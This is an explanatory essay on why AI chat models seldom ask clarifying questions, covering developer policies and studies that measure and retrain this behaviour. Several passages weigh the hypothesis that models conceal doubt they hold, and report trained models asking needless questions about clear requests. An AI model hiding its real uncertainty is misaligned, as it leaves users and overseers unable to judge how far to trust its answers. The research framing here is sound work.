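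The case for answering first is much weaker when a model acts for the user. A user can ignore a bad suggestion for a Thai restaurant, but if they tell an agent to order pad thai, they will get whatever it orders. In an example that thezvi quotes from the October 2026 Spec, the model has access to an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants it to choose a restaurant, mention the allergy and offer to add a note before it places the order. OpenAI considers it bad to order without regard to the allergy or to add the note without asking. The unapproved note may be a good guess about what the user wants, but it irreversibly gives the restaurant private health information.

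Anthropic also has a written policy, a constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. A developer that relies on character presumably leaves more to the model's judgment, including when to ask a clarifying question. When a model answers without asking, it would then be harder to tell whether that was the developer's decision or the model's.

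#### Instructions from the companies that build products

Companies that build products on a model also have much influence over whether it answers first, because they write its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users often don't see. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to these companies about a model it launched on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A developer who wants it to carry on without waiting may have to tell it to.

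OpenAI suggests prompting the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes a lot, if it can't continue, or if the user has to make a decision. It should also check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. With different prompts, two products built on the same post-trained model could ask questions at very different rates.

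Search Engine Journal also mentions a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays the user less. In the two-drafts example, the model could start on the meeting agenda while it waited to hear which draft to summarise. The more often developers can arrange this, the less reason there is for the model to guess.

### Did training put the policy into practice?

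A written rule shows what a developer wants, but training may not have achieved it. In the first draft of its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to give the document to researchers and data labellers as guidelines for preference training. The company had not yet used the Spec this way, although it had based parts of it on documentation from earlier preference training. Labellers who read that a good assistant attempts an answer could plausibly rate replies accordingly, and the model would then learn to attempt answers.

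OpenAI doesn't claim that the route works perfectly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec "a north star" and present a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI probably wouldn't need these tests if writing a rule were enough to change a model.

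The timing also limits what the published policy can explain. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 hardly ever asked clarifying questions in 2023, before OpenAI had published any version of the Spec. The earlier labelling documentation may have encouraged this, but the rule OpenAI later published was to ask when necessary. Most of the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* also rarely asked, but the prompt told them to answer directly, so the result doesn't show that they broke the rule.

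Developers do deliberately change how models reply. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an update of 29 October that made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. OpenAI applied it to the free and cheapest plans but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The default for whether a model asks a clarifying question before answering could vary between products in the same way, though the update doesn't show that OpenAI has chosen that default deliberately.

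### The conversational-priors study

Before this guidance became so detailed, a team from Microsoft and the University of Maryland had argued that chat models had the wrong default. In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, examined 600 English queries of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model sorted the queries by how much important information they lacked. It classed more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without some missing fact. (The paper's conclusion gives the figure as over 25%.)

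One of these queries was a request for places to park near 72nd Street, and another was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." Both lack facts that would help, but neither forces a choice between two distinct meanings. A reply listing a few common reasons for a friend's silence might well be useful. So the 23% is not an estimate of how often a chat model picks the wrong reading. People had also not yet checked the classifier's labels, and Herlihy and colleagues call doing so an important next step.

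The team then defined types of response. Their example is a user who asks whether an outfit suits an event:

| Type of response | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A statement that the model can't answer |
| Direct response | An answer such as "Yes, it is!", with no questions or hedging |
| Hedge | Many answers that depend on things like the dress code, fabric and colours |
| Clarify | Up to three questions, such as what the user is wearing |
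| Interrogate | More than three questions |

Two further categories cover empty and miscellaneous replies. The team calls a model's usual mix of these types its "conversational prior". They measured it for GPT-4, with its default system message, on the real queries and on invented requests for films, gifts and plants. Direct responses were by far the most common at every level of underspecification, but GPT-4 hedged more and asked more questions as the requests left out more information.

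#### Was the default a mistake?

Herlihy and colleagues simulated people looking for films to find out whether this default served users badly. Each simulated user had up to four requirements but might reveal only one or none at first. The team scored each recommendation by the share of requirements it met. When the model began with a few questions, a second language model answered them for the user. Asking first scored nothing on the opening turn, but it led to clearly better recommendations on the next one, especially when the user had revealed very little. Questions were also shorter on average than other kinds of reply, which the team treats as a sign that they are less work for the user.

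But the simulation ended as soon as the model recommended anything, so a user who got a poor list could never reply, "I've seen those, and I don't like horror". The chance to make such corrections is the main reason to think a quick attempt is good enough. Only a model that asked a question received a second message from the user. The experiment shows that extra information improves recommendations. Testing whether a question is a better way to get that information than a first attempt would require a simulation in which users could also object to the answer.

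When the team told GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information and then respond accordingly, it behaved much as before. When they told it to ask about important factors the user had not specified, and otherwise to answer, it asked many questions about the vaguest requests and answered the complete ones directly. The difference is what one would expect if GPT-4 could recognise gaps but answered by default. It would also fit a model that had learned to conceal its doubt.

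Herlihy and colleagues conclude that models tuned on human feedback favour immediately useful replies too heavily. They conjecture that this comes from raters who judge single turns and may not share users' preferences. They did not test a base model or different stages of training, so the study describes GPT-4's default behaviour but does not establish its cause. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

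### Do users want to be asked?

The simulated film-seekers answered every question that concerned one of their requirements. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be unwilling or unable to do this, and that some would leave. They cite earlier studies in which people engaged with clarifying questions from search engines and older conversational systems. People who type a few words into a search box may expect less from the first response than people who write to a chat model, so these studies offer only limited support for asking more questions in chat. The team calls for similar studies of modern chatbots.

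People probably differ too much in how often they want clarifying questions for one rate to suit everybody. When OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, it argued that a reply's style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences, Infobae reports. It wants models to treat users' comments and context as evidence of those preferences. By the same reasoning, a model could ask fewer questions of someone who always answers "just pick one".

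Herlihy and colleagues propose a way of learning such preferences from past conversations that users have rated. For a conversation C, the system estimates the rating Q that would follow from each type of response τ, then chooses the type with the highest estimate:

chosen response type = argmax_τ Q(C, τ)

In the film simulation, the system averaged the results for the five most similar past queries. This method led to better recommendations than GPT-4's default, particularly for the vaguest requests, and slightly better ones than the prompt about important factors. But the simulation could supply exact scores because the team knew every user's requirements. Real ratings depend on what users notice. Someone who got a fluent summary of the wrong draft may give it top marks before the meeting, and the system would learn that answering directly works well.

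### A low rate of asking

If developers can set how often a model asks clarifying questions, that rate is weak evidence of what the model infers or doubts. Suppose a company tells its model never to ask when a mistake would be easy to correct. The model will then ask nothing about such requests whether it is rightly confident, overconfident, or unsure without showing it, so the lack of questions would support neither the pragmatic account nor the overconfidence account. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, because a developer could also tell a model with excellent judgment to confirm everything.

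The design account can be true alongside either pragmatic inference or learned overconfidence. A policy of answering first needs a good guess, which pragmatic inference could supply. The policy can also make it reasonable for a model to leave its doubt unstated. A model that assigns the cousin reading a 40% probability may still do best to answer at once if the user will see the guess and can correct it in seconds. In that case, the model omits its doubt because the developer judged that asking would waste time, not because the model is overconfident.

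Erasing a model's doubt would undermine a policy of answering first, because the model has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong to decide when to ask instead. If it badly underestimates that chance, it will apply the developer's rule correctly but still answer when the developer would have wanted it to ask.

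## What evidence would separate the explanations?

Suppose two assistants both ask a clarifying question before 75% of requests like "Send Alex the draft". One may pick its moments well while the other asks at random. The regret rule, under which an assistant asks when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a question, shows how much this matters. Take four equally common situations, in each of which a question costs the user half a minute:

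| Chance of the wrong Alex | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of sending at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes | Send |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | Ask |

An assistant that follows the rule asks in three of the four cells and loses an average of (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.425 minutes. One that never asks loses an average of 9.3 minutes. One that asks at random 75% of the time loses an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 9.3 = 2.7 minutes. Overall rates of asking therefore cannot separate the explanations, because the random asker asks as often as the rule-follower but loses over six times as much time.

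The average time lost can also be misleading. An assistant that always asks loses an average of 0.5 minutes, barely more than the rule-follower, even though it ignores both its uncertainty and the stakes. Researchers need to know in which cells the model asks questions and what it estimated in each.

### Seven tests and their predictions

| Test | Pragmatic account | Concealed doubt | Erased doubt | Design account | Main confound | Nearest study |
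|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints of one model | Confidence and accuracy rise together | Estimates stay accurate, questions disappear | Confidence rises more than accuracy | Questions change where the policy enters the training or the prompt | Base models may not understand the task | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Compare with people's readings | Estimates match people's, and the model commits where people agree | Estimates match people's, but the model commits even where people split | One reading gets far more weight than people give it | Commitment follows the policy, whether or not people agree | People may have had other information | Srikanth and colleagues |
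| Vary doubt and stakes together | Asking rises with both | Internal doubt varies, asking hardly does | Asking rises with the stakes only | Asking follows the policy's categories, such as irreversible actions | Mentioning the stakes may itself prompt caution | Tsvilodub and colleagues, on people |
| Flip the likeliest reading | Choice flips, with most questions near the balance point | Choice flips and internal doubt peaks, without questions | Choice jumps from one near-certainty to another | Choice flips, type of reply stays the same | The model may miss the new cue | Poelitz and colleagues |
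| Strengthen or weaken the ambiguity signal | Questions rise or fall from a sensible level | Strengthening brings out well-placed questions | Extra questions are badly placed | Little effect until instructions permit questions | The signal may be general reluctance to answer | Nikas and colleagues |
| Permit questions | A few more, where they are worth asking | Many more, well placed | Few more, or badly placed | Many more, because the instruction replaces the default | Permission may suggest that something is unclear | Wang and colleagues |
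| Change only the reward | Extra questions are mostly needless | Well-placed questions after little training | Good placement has to be learned | Whatever rate of asking the developer rewards | Training may teach a new ability | Ellinger and Groh |

The concealed-doubt and design columns are often similar, because both allow a model to have a doubt and not mention it. Cases where the developer's policy calls for a question can help separate them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, models should check with the user before taking actions that depend heavily on what the user intended. If a model puts a 40% chance on the user meaning the cousin and still sends a confidential draft to the colleague, that policy cannot explain why it didn't ask.

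### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints

Some developers release the versions of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can give every version the same unclear requests, each with a known intended reading, and record how often it asks for clarification and how much probability it puts on each reading. They can measure the probabilities by scoring fixed continuations such as "The user means Alex from work" and "The user means cousin Alex". This works even if the base model doesn't behave like an assistant.

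Shaikh and colleagues tracked questions across checkpoints but did not measure the probabilities of different readings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured probabilities before and after post-training, but on exam questions. A decisive test would take both measurements on the same unclear requests. Running the final model with and without a product's system prompt would also show whether it answers first because of its weights or its instructions.

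A comparison between checkpoints has to match more than the wording of the prompts. Madge and colleagues found that models built for step-by-step reasoning asked more clarifying questions, and that prompting other models to reason this way produced some of the same increase. If only the final checkpoint could reason before replying, researchers might attribute an effect of the reasoning to its training. Worked examples in the prompt help base models follow the task, but an example that contains a clarifying question may also make the model more likely to ask one.

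### Comparing a model with the people who wrote the request

One test compares the weight a model puts on each reading with how often people who write the same request intend that reading. Finding out what the writers meant is difficult. Readers can report how they understood a request, but they may make the same mistakes as the model.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, consider it impractical to collect the true distribution of intended readings, because it changes with time, place and the individual. They instead used search questions that annotators had answered before other annotators listed the possible readings, and treated each original answer as a sample of what a user might have meant.

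Without clarification, GPT-3 was right 51.8% of the time on these samples, which used readings that people had chosen, and 22.7% of the time when every listed reading counted equally. When the model received a clarifying question and answer that settled the reading, the scores were 61.8% and 40.8%. About 21 of the original 29 points of difference remained even though the model no longer had to infer the reading, so much of the gap probably came from GPT-3 knowing more facts about common readings than about rare ones, rather than from pragmatic inference. Two Llama 2 chat models showed the same pattern.

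Comparisons of models with people need a condition in which the model is told the intended reading. Otherwise, a model that lacks the facts needed to answer can look like one that misunderstood the user.

### Varying doubt, stakes and context

The four cells at the start of this section are a small version of the test that varies doubt and stakes together. A model that follows the pragmatic account should send the draft only in the first cell. If post-training has left the model unable to distinguish a 10% chance of error from a 50% chance, it may still respond to the stakes and ask in both sixty-minute cells. A policy of checking before high-stakes actions would produce the same pattern, so researchers would also have to measure the model's estimates of the chance of error.

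Moderate overconfidence cannot explain why a model doesn't ask a question when the stakes are high. Suppose a model puts the chance of error at 5% when it is really 40%. If a mistake would waste an hour, the model's own estimate still implies an expected loss of 3 minutes from sending the draft, six times as long as a question would take. A model that sends it anyway either puts the chance of error below about 0.8% or is not weighing the time a mistake would waste. The second is a serious possibility, because You et al. found that models struggled to combine their uncertainty with the price of help even when both were stated.

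The stakes in the test also have to come from the task itself. If a prompt includes the warning "a mistake would waste an hour", a model may become cautious because of the word "mistake" rather than the lost hour. Researchers could instead keep the instruction the same and change the draft from a lunch menu to a list of salaries.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a benchmark that could help with scoring. It hides the user's intent from the model but lets it converse freely. Software converts each clarifying question into a standard type of action and each reply into a fixed piece of information. Researchers can then assess whether the model asked something useful, used the reply and stopped asking in time, none of which a count of question marks would show.

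#### Changing which reading is likeliest

A stricter test changes the context step by step until the likeliest reading flips. Suppose again that this user calls the colleague just "Alex" nine times in ten and the cousin just "Alex" three times in ten. Bayes' rule gives the following results:

- If the context makes the colleague 75% likely, the bare name raises this to 90%.
- If the context favours neither person, the bare name raises the colleague's chance from 50% to 75%.
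- If the context makes the colleague only 25% likely, the bare name brings the two people level at 50%.

A competent listener should therefore be most doubtful when the context favours the cousin by three to one, rather than when it is neutral. If the model asks questions most often at that point, it is combining the context with the evidence from the user's wording, as the pragmatic account claims. If the model were concealing its doubt, its estimates would be most uncertain at that point, but its questions would not peak there. If its doubt had been erased, the model would switch from near-certainty about the colleague to near-certainty about the cousin as the context changed, with little hesitation in between.

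Poelitz and colleagues saw something like this jump when they added look-alike pieces to a puzzle, but their models also misread some of the images. A text version of the test would avoid that problem. Researchers would still have to check that the model had registered each change of context, for example by asking about it in a separate run.

### Estimating doubt by simulating the user

Several of these tests require a measure of doubt about meaning that leaves out doubt about facts. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, attempts this by having the model play both sides of a clarifying exchange:

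1. The model reads the request and writes the clarifying question it considers most likely.
2. It then writes ten replies to that question, as different users might.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement implies another, groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups from the share of replies in each.

For "Send Alex the draft", the question might be "Alex from work, or your cousin?" The entropy is 0.67 if six simulated users choose the colleague and four choose the cousin, and 0 if all ten choose the colleague. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, a user asks how many Grammys Whitney Houston has. Of the five simulated replies they list, four refer to awards she had won and one to nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50.

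Simulating the users does not require knowing how many awards she won. If researchers instead sampled answers to the original question, the answers might vary because the model lacked the correct number, and a clarifying question would not help with that.

#### How well INTENT-SIM works

Zhang and Choi tested whether the entropy could identify requests that the model would get wrong at first and right after clarification. They used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models on question answering, translation and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. For each of six combinations of model and task, they measured how often a request that clarification would fix got a higher score than one it would not. INTENT-SIM scored between 50.1% and 62.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was the best of the four methods in four of the six combinations.

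They also fixed the share of requests on which the system could ask a question, so systems could differ only in which requests they asked about, not in how often they asked. With questions allowed on 30% of requests, using INTENT-SIM to choose them gave GPT-3 49% of the improvement in question answering that clarifying every request would have brought. Choosing at random would have given about 30%. But sampling GPT-3's answers and measuring how much they varied worked equally well, so INTENT-SIM's simulated users added nothing in that case.

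These are weak results from old models, and INTENT-SIM has a more basic problem as evidence of concealed doubt. Its first step has the model generate a clarifying question, which may introduce a reading that the model would not have considered while answering. The method is better suited to comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training. If the simulated replies became much less varied and the model did not become correspondingly better at choosing readings, that would be evidence that post-training had erased doubt. Zhang and Choi did not make this comparison.

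#### When repeated answers agree

Another approach is to measure disagreement between models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives one query to several different models, groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It treats an entropy of at least 0.45 as a sign that the query may need clarification. A separate model judges whether important information is missing, and if the two signals conflict, another model makes the decision.

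Yang and colleagues note that some queries get varied answers even though reasonable assumptions would be enough to answer them, while others get consistent answers even though essential information is missing. The second kind would be a problem here, because if similar post-training had taught every model to assume the colleague, the models would all agree and the entropy would be zero, even if 40% of users meant the cousin.

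Saparina and Lapata found that sampling one model repeatedly can miss other readings almost completely. Their test set, Ambrosia, contains database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. When they gave the chat model Qwen3 4B an ordinary instruction to write a database query, none of its responses mentioned an ambiguity. It also failed to produce all the valid queries for any request, even in ten attempts.

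Saparina and Lapata conclude that the model's output distribution does not inherently capture ambiguity. We would expect this if later training had erased the model's doubt, but they did not sample the base model, which may not have captured ambiguity any better. They also used the developer's recommended settings, which drop the less likely options for each word once the likelier ones add up to 80%. If the choice between readings comes down to one word, a reading the model gives a 15% chance may never appear in the samples.

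### Changing the signal and permitting questions

Strengthening an internal ambiguity signal tests whether it can affect the reply, and weakening it tests whether the model normally relies on it. If doubt causes a model to reply "Which Alex?", weakening the signal should stop the question. Nikas and colleagues also tried weakening the signal, by subtracting an ambiguity direction, on a question about the current Dalai Lama. The model replied that the question was unambiguous, as it had without the intervention. Because the question was clear, this test cannot show whether weakening the signal hides real doubt.

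*AmbiSteer* (2026) combined steering with instructions in three models that answer questions about images. In one test of 300 ambiguous items, the models almost never asked for clarification without steering or instructions, and all three still asked on fewer than 20% of the items with steering alone. Qwen3-VL asked on 3% of the items with steering alone, 44% with an instruction alone, and 92% with both. Molmo2 already responded strongly to the instruction and gained less from adding steering, while InternVL3.5 gained much more.

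If a model answers first by default, we would expect an internal signal to have little effect until an instruction permits questions. Concealed doubt could also explain this result. But the steering may only have amplified whatever the instruction had started, including a readiness to ask about anything. A high rate of questions on ambiguous items is evidence of doubt only if the same treatment doesn't raise the rate on clear items.

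A model that is allowed to ask for clarification can still ask about the wrong questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B that it could ask or answer at each turn. It asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions about financial tables and 41.0% of the clear ones. If training had only suppressed accurate doubts, permission to ask should have led the model to ask more often about the ambiguous questions. The result is consistent with training having erased those doubts, but the model may never have been good at spotting this kind of ambiguity.

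One prompt is also a poor test of what a model can do. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on two code-writing models. As they added worked examples, CodeLlama asked questions more often at first and then less often. It asked none when told to reason step by step. For DeepSeek Coder, step-by-step reasoning worked better than any number of examples they tried. Someone who tried only the step-by-step prompt on CodeLlama might have concluded that the model had no uncertainty to express.

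### What retraining shows

Changing the reward while a model's abilities stay fixed would show how much of its commitment comes from incentives. Ellinger and Groh's preference training came close to this. On ClearRef, their set of conversations with a clear referent, Llama 3.1 8B gave about as many correct replies after training as before, but it shifted towards types of reply that take the user more effort to deal with. Some of the added caution was unnecessary, since the referents were already clear.

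Zhang, Knox and Choi had already shown that changing the reward can make a model ask more questions. They used double-turn preferences, in which people rate a question by the answer that follows it. Newer experiments separate the effects of different parts of a reward, or reward the model for something other than asking.

#### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues call their training method CIGAsk. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarification. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o playing a user whose real intent it knew. The reward had three parts:

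reward = quality of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain + ambiguity bonus

information gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities, so the standard stays fixed as the model learns. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 90%, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward. The ambiguity bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about a request that the dataset labels ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and it is zero when the model answers a clear request directly.

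The information gain rewards good questions. In one example, a user wanted "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

Li and colleagues trained versions without some parts of the reward. The table gives results for 1,952 questions about financial tables, in percentages. The last column covers only the questions on which each version asked for clarification, so the rows do not compare exactly the same items:

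| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reward for the answer only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| Answer and information gain | 17.1 | 3.6 | 73.3 |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| All three parts | 87.3 | 26.0 | 76.8 |

The bonus accounted for most of the change in when the model asked, while the information gain mainly made its questions more useful. Since all the reinforcement learning began from the same fine-tuned model, this is good evidence that rewards can raise or lower how often a model asks.

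The full version still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions. Because only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its clarifying questions were needless. A version built on Gemma-2-9B did much better, asking for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and 3.1% of the clear ones.

The version that rewarded only the answer bears most directly on concealed doubt. The reward covered the whole conversation, so a model with accurate doubts could have earned more by asking for clarification in the right places, but the model hardly did so. However, the fine-tuned model had never asked for clarification on the test questions, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. The model might have had real doubts but asked too rarely for the reward to reinforce asking.

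The results come from single training runs with a cooperative simulated user. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a small model that often misreported the user's intent, the trained model asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%. People who give vague or mistaken answers might weaken the training in the same way.

#### Rewarding a model for listing readings

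Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B to list each reading of a request, up to five, with its answer. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model covers. For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct. If both Alexes are plausible, listing only the colleague earns 0.5 and listing both earns 1. If only the colleague is plausible, adding the cousin reduces the reward from 1 to 0.5.

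Training raised the share of ambiguous Ambrosia requests for which the model gave every valid query from 3.8% to 74.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same instruction to list possible readings and run at its highest reasoning setting, scored 16.0%. Poor database skills are unlikely to explain that score, because GPT-5.4 found the right query for 82.2% of the clear requests. Either it did not identify the other readings, or it used a different standard from the dataset's for what counts as a reading. Neither explanation suggests that it had a full list of readings and left some out.

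The training carried over to AmbiQT, a set of requests about real databases that the model had not trained on. The model gave every valid query for 49.1% of these requests, up from 9.3% before training. With supervised fine-tuning on Ambrosia instead, the figure was 9.1%. General knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, so the reward had not made the model more capable in general. On a set of conversational questions, however, the model answered only 40.7% of the clear questions correctly, partly because it kept adding readings that nobody had intended.

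The mix of training examples mattered as much as the reward. Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous requests until they outnumbered clear ones by three to one. Without this step, the share of Ambrosia requests for which the model produced every valid query fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. They explain that clear requests are easier and that training on them steadily rewards a single answer. Ordinary post-training could teach commitment in the same way if most of its examples have one accepted answer, even if no rater ever penalizes a clarifying question.

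#### Clarification tuning for code

Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train DeepSeek Coder on 29,896 examples. To create them, they had Google's Gemini make programming problems ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and write suitable clarifying questions. One test problem breaks off after saying the function should return "True if there are two distinct elements in the list that". The original model wrote code anyway, while the tuned one said that the description seemed incomplete and asked for the rest.

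After tuning, the model asked questions on 57.4% of the unclear test problems, up from 24.1%. A version trained only on the words of its replies asked on 63.6%. The share of responses with a useful question rose from 21.3% to 47.7% and 51.9%, respectively. The original model asked questions on half of the incomplete problems but only 1.8% of the contradictory ones, so a general tendency not to ask does not fully explain its low rate. Tuning raised the rate on contradictory problems to 48.8%.

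The tuned models solved fewer problems after receiving answers to their questions. The share of programs that passed every test on the first attempt fell from 42.0% to 35.3% and 29.4% in the tuned models. On ordinary, fully specified problems, it stayed at about 73% to 75%, so their general programming ability had not declined. The tuning taught them to ask at the start, but may have left them poor at using the reply.

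*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in question answering. After supervised fine-tuning, the models chose correctly between asking and answering on 68% to 71% of ambiguous turns and lost only one or two points on clear turns. Their final answers improved much less, so a model that asks at the right time may still ask about the wrong thing.

### A suppressed ability or a new one?

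Successful retraining doesn't show that the model was already uncertain without expressing it, because the training in each of these methods could teach it what counts as unclear. CIGAsk uses labels that identify ambiguous requests, Saparina and Lapata use sets of valid answers, and Wu and colleagues supply the clarifying questions themselves.

A useful control would train a second copy of the model with the ambiguity labels shuffled. This copy would earn the same reward for asking, but the reward would not depend on whether the request was unclear. Suppose it learns to ask on half of all requests. If it asks on 70% of the ambiguous ones and 30% of the clear ones, it must already have been able to tell, to some degree, which requests called for a question, and the training only made it more willing to ask. If it asks on 50% of each, it needed the real labels to learn when to ask.

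The shuffled copy might still ask about short or oddly worded requests because they look unusual. Researchers should therefore match clear and ambiguous requests for length and detail, and compare the model's new questions with its estimates from before training. If it now asks about Alex mainly in situations where it had already given the cousin a substantial chance, the training has probably let it express uncertainty it already had.

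Researchers could also train a model on some kinds of ambiguity and test it on others. If a model that learns to ask which year the user means also asks which Alex they mean, it is probably drawing on something more general than the training examples. Saparina and Lapata's results on AmbiQT suggest this, but AmbiQT shares some kinds of ambiguity with the training set.

Even clear evidence of suppression would not show what caused it. A base model may represent two readings and still continue the text with one, because people who write about Alex rarely ask which Alex they mean. To attribute the suppression to post-training, researchers would have to give the base model and the chat model the same shuffled training. If the base model quickly began to ask in the right places and the chat model needed much more training to do so, post-training would be the likely cause.
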